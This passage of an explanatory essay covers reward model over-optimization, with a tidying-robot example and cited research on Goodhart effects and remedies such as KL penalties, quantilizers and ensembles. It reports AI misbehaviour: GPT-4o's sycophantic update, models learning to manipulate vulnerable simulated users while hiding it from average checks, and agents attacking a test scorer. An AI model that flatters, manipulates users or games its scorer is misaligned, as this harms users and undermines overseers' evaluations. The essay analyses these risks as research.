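Suppose the true values of the plans follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the errors follow the same curve, independently of the true values. The learned score is the sum of the two, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning plan scores about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.5.

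Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of such a score is real:

expected true value = score × variance of true value ÷ (variance of true value + variance of error)

The two variances are equal here, so half of the winning plan's score, about 1.8, is its true value, and the other half is error.

| Plans compared | Winner's score | Winner's true value | True value of the best plan |
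|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

As the robot compares more plans, it overestimates the winner by more, but the winner's true value also keeps rising. Under these assumptions, searching harder is therefore never harmful in itself, though the overestimate can still cause a bad decision. If the top-rated of 100 plans requires interrupting dinner, which the owner values at -2.5 points, the robot expects a net gain of 1 point, but the actual result is a net loss of 0.7.

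### When a few errors are enormous

Some distributions produce extreme values much more often than bell curves do. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as that value grows. Suppose the robot overestimates one plan in 100 by more than 10 points, and one in 10,000 by more than 100. If it compares 10,000 plans, it will probably find one with an error of about 100. The best plan is truly worth only 3.9, so the robot nearly always picks the plan with the largest error. On average, that plan's true value is close to 0, no better than a plan chosen at random.

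*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result. If the errors are independent of the true values and have much heavier tails, then options with extremely high scores are worth no more than average. If the errors are light-tailed and the true values have no upper limit, the options keep getting better as their scores rise.

Kwa and colleagues also sampled the scores of two reward models. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too, though one test was ambiguous. But the models were small, and the reassuring result requires the errors to be independent of the true values, which the researchers say they probably aren't in practice.

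Pursuing a learned score can also lead to disaster when none of its errors are enormous. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that controls two railway switches with four possible settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains crash, at 0. The agent agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1, so it chooses the crash every time even though it is right about 75% of the settings. With 20 switches there are over a million settings, and the agent could be right about all but one of them and still choose a crash.

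Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no outcome perfect, a score with even one mistake can be catastrophic. A test of overall accuracy therefore can't rule out such a score, but the proof doesn't show that training is likely to produce one.

Another of their results is more encouraging for vague standards. Suppose the owner would be completely satisfied with a third of all possible kitchens, and the learned score can't exceed the mark for a perfect one. Pursuing that score would guarantee a disaster only if it underrated all of those kitchens and gave a terrible one the top mark. Aiming for a standard like "tidy enough" may therefore be safer than searching for the single best kitchen. The protection is limited, because a bad kitchen could still tie with the good ones for the top mark.

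### Why searching leads to strange cases

A reward model is most reliable for outcomes like the ones people have judged, and a search for high scores tends to move away from those. Gao and colleagues give the example of training data in which longer answers are always better. A reward model may learn from this to reward length without limit, even long after extra length stops helping. Similarly, if the owner has only seen photos of counters with between 5 and 40 objects, and always preferred the emptier one, the robot may give its highest score to a kitchen with no kettle and no food.

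Searching also leads to borderline cases. Say the robot earns a point for each piece of rubbish it throws out. It starts with eggshells and empty packets. Once these are gone, it can earn more only by throwing out things its model barely counts as rubbish, such as last month's birthday card. Models trained on different data are likely to classify these objects differently, and the owner may have no settled view of them either. If 2% of the objects in the kitchen are borderline, the model could be 98% accurate on a test of randomly chosen objects, yet all the robot's remaining work would be on the borderline 2%.

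Another common mistake is to reward a step towards a goal as if it were part of the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a slight confusion of this kind can lead to severe misalignment. Suppose a robot earns 100 points once a day for a clean counter, and the reward model mistakenly gives it 1 point for each minute it stands at a dirty counter with a sponge. The robot can earn 1,440 points a day by standing there without cleaning.

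### Over-optimization in reward models

Gao and colleagues measured these effects in language models in 2022. Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimized language models for the smaller models' scores. Those scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell, which researchers call *over-optimization*.

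In some of the experiments, the system wrote n answers and kept the one that the small reward model scored highest. The true score then followed a simple formula:

true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the system's choice of answers has moved from the original model's. α measures how useful the reward model is at first, and β measures how quickly it becomes misleading. If α is 1 and β is 0.2 (invented values), the true score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which means choosing from about 1,400 answers. Choosing from 60,000 lowers the true score to 1.16.

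Larger reward models and more data gave better true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than guessing.

An example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) helps to explain the rise and fall. Its numbers can describe a robot with three ways to clear a counter. At first, the robot puts things away properly 49% of the time, stacks them in piles 49% of the time, and hides everything in the oven 2% of the time. The true values of these results are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The learned score is 60% true value and 40% something irrelevant. Suppose the irrelevant part is how bare the counter looks in a photo, which is 1 for the oven and 0 for the others. The learned scores are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

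As in RLHF, training multiplies each starting probability by exp(k × score) and rescales:

| k | Put away | Piles | Oven | Average learned score | Average true worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 55% | 0% | 45% | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Mild training helps because the score correctly ranks the two common options. Stronger training mostly increases the share of the rare option, which the score misranks.

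Later work also found over-optimization in methods like DPO, which have no separate reward model (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024). According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), over-optimization is remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

But a flawed score doesn't always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer still ranks the answers perfectly. Where the errors occur matters more. In *Chasing the Tail* (2025), reward models that misjudged the best answers looked acceptable under mild optimization, but results collapsed as optimization increased. A reward model that could rank the best answers accurately was good enough to guide training.

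More data allows stronger optimization, but with steeply diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a limit on the true improvement that M comparisons can support. The limit is roughly proportional to √log M, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise it by only about 41%. The formula closely fitted their experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A formula with log M instead of its square root fitted nearly as well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the fact that returns diminish.

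Gao et al. and Aouad et al. both used a large reward model to measure true quality, so each answer had an exact score. Gao et al. acknowledge that this leaves out any gap between people's labels and what they actually want. The experiments therefore show what happens when a true score exists and the system has learned it imperfectly, but not where the peak would be if people disagreed or had no settled view.

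### The flattering update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, *sycophantic*. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, a sycophantic model single-mindedly pursues human approval, for example with flattery. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

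OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The new model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had made other changes that each looked beneficial on its own. Its early assessment was that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

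OpenAI's tests didn't catch the problem. The model did well on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive results from users. OpenAI's written principles already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no test for it before launch.

This wasn't a controlled experiment, so nobody can say how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up ratings. The failure of the tests is easier to explain, because the user trial measured approval, which was also part of what the training rewarded. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in that trial. The expert testers could notice the problem because they judged the model by a different standard.

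### Changing the person instead of the answer

A robot that maximizes its owner's approval can do so by doing better work or by making her easier to please. It could praise her taste whenever she approves of a bare counter, until she stops asking for the spice jars. A system with an exact goal, such as winning at chess, can't succeed by changing what counts as a win. But if people partly construct their preferences when asked, a system that influences them can change the standard they judge it by.

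In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. The models learned to manipulate these users to get better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models could learn to identify them and treat everyone else normally, so a check on average behaviour could easily miss the manipulation. Using another model to filter out bad answers during training helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others. It is uncertain how readily real users would respond in the same way as the simulated ones.

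Carroll and colleagues studied recommendation systems in 2022, using simulated users. A system trained to keep people engaged over a long period can increase engagement by shifting their tastes towards content that is easier to supply. The researchers proposed penalizing shifts outside a range considered safe. Someone must then decide which shifts are safe, and people's tastes also change for good reasons, such as learning to enjoy a new kind of music.

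Systems can also target the scoring process itself. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in 2026 on agents that attacked another company's systems during a cybersecurity test, apparently in large part to find out how the test's scorer worked. A learned reward model could become a target in the same way, although a test scorer isn't a model of human values. Gao and colleagues believed that the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak for such strategies, and warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could use them.

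### Staying close to known behaviour

The usual remedy is RLHF's penalty for drifting too far from the original model, as measured by the KL divergence. In the counter example, this means choosing a small k. A k of 10 works well, but the developers can find that value only with a measure of true worth, which they lack. Aouad and colleagues suggest letting the permitted divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

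In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked much like stopping training early. It did not measurably improve the true score for the same distance from the original model, although they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can also fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose one in 10,000 of the original robot's plans has an error above 100 points, and these errors average 200. If training raises the share of such plans to one in 100, the average score goes up by about 2 points, at a KL divergence of 0.036. Now suppose one plan in a million has an error above 1,000, and these errors average 2,000. Raising the share of those plans to one in 1,000 adds the same 2 points at a divergence of only 0.006. The robot can therefore get the same gain from more extreme errors with a smaller change in its behaviour. A cap on the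 reward prevents this failure.

Staying close also limits what the system can achieve. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* argues that a very capable system with a fixed, imperfect goal tends to cause disaster, but that limiting its capabilities by the right amount can make the same goal useful. A robot that stays close to ordinary tidying is unlikely to store the kettle in the garden, but it is also unlikely to find a much better way to arrange the cupboards. It will also keep any bad habits it started with.

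Developers can instead collect new judgments as the system's behaviour changes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated the process four times, each time gathering comparisons of the latest model's answers. Over-optimization decreased, especially when they kept the data from every round. However, most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth. Restarting from the original model each round was reliable but limited how far the system could improve. Models that continued from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early over-optimization.

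### Choosing at random from the good options

A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, picks at random from the top-scoring share of ordinary options instead of taking the highest-scoring one. In the bell-curve example, if the robot picks at random from the top 10 of its 100 plans, the true value averages about 1.2, compared with 1.8 when it takes the top plan.

In return, the robot is less likely to choose a plan it has badly misjudged. Suppose one in 10,000 ordinary plans would burn down the kitchen, but the learned score ranks that plan first. A robot that picks the highest-scoring plan will always choose it. A robot that picks at random from the top 10% is at most 10 times as likely to choose any given plan as one that picks at random from all of them, so the risk of a fire is at most one in 1,000.

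If the robot took that risk every day for a year, the chance of at least one fire would be about 31%, compared with 4% for a robot that chose its plans entirely at random. The owner would be unlikely to accept either, so the method needs a set of ordinary plans that is already very safe.

Picking at random from a smaller top share of plans improves the plans but weakens the protection. Kwa and colleagues show that when errors are heavy-tailed, choosing at random among plans above an extremely high threshold also fails, because nearly all of those plans owe their scores to error. Cross and colleagues recommend designs like quantilizers on theoretical grounds, without testing them in experiments.

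Random choice also helps when the standard is vague, because the robot doesn't need to know which of several good kitchens is best. It still needs a cutoff for what counts as good, and the owner's idea of "tidy enough" may not give an exact one.

### Avoiding what plausible values disagree about

Another remedy is to learn several reward models and distrust outcomes that they score differently. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) recommends estimating uncertainty this way. Worst-case planning and low-quantile scoring use a similar idea.

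Even averaging the models' scores can help. If four models make independent errors of the original size, the plan with the highest average score out of 100 is worth 2.2 instead of 1.8. If half the variance of the errors is common to all four, it is worth 2.0, and if they all make the same errors, there is no improvement. Models trained on the same photos may all give a high score to hiding crumbs in the cutlery drawer, and a penalty for disagreement would not lower that score.

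The penalty can also work against people whose preferences really differ. In the earlier pans example, half the people gave the drawer a 5 and half gave it a 1, for an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. Half gave the oven a 2 and half gave it a 1, for an average of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the robot subtracts 1.5 standard deviations from each average, the drawer scores 0 and the oven scores 0.75. The robot then puts the pans in the oven, which nobody likes, because people disagree less about the oven than about the drawer.

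### Which methods are most exposed

Methods that learn from approval or engagement seem the most vulnerable, because the system can raise its score by influencing the people who give the feedback. Ordinary RLHF with paid raters is less open to this, since the raters don't usually use the system in their daily lives. Its reward models are still vulnerable to over-optimization, particularly if developers train hard against a fixed one.

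Written principles have a similar weakness when the reward comes from a language model's judgments of compliance. If the judge interprets "don't waste food" too generously, training will favour answers that exploit that interpretation. Using the same judge to check the finished system would repeat the mistake OpenAI made with user approval.

Learning values from behaviour has a different weakness, because a wrong model of people's mistakes produces errors that don't cancel out. A robot that treats late-night snacking as a considered preference may do almost no harm if it only predicts what its owner will eat, but it will fill the cupboards with crisps if it plans the shopping to maximize that preference.

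Inverse reward design and assistance games offer more protection, as long as the system remains uncertain about the reward function and acts on that uncertainty. A system that thinks an extreme plan could be terrible has less reason to pursue it, and in an assistance game it can ask a human first. But if the system becomes confident in the wrong reward function, it will pursue that function as hard as any other system would.
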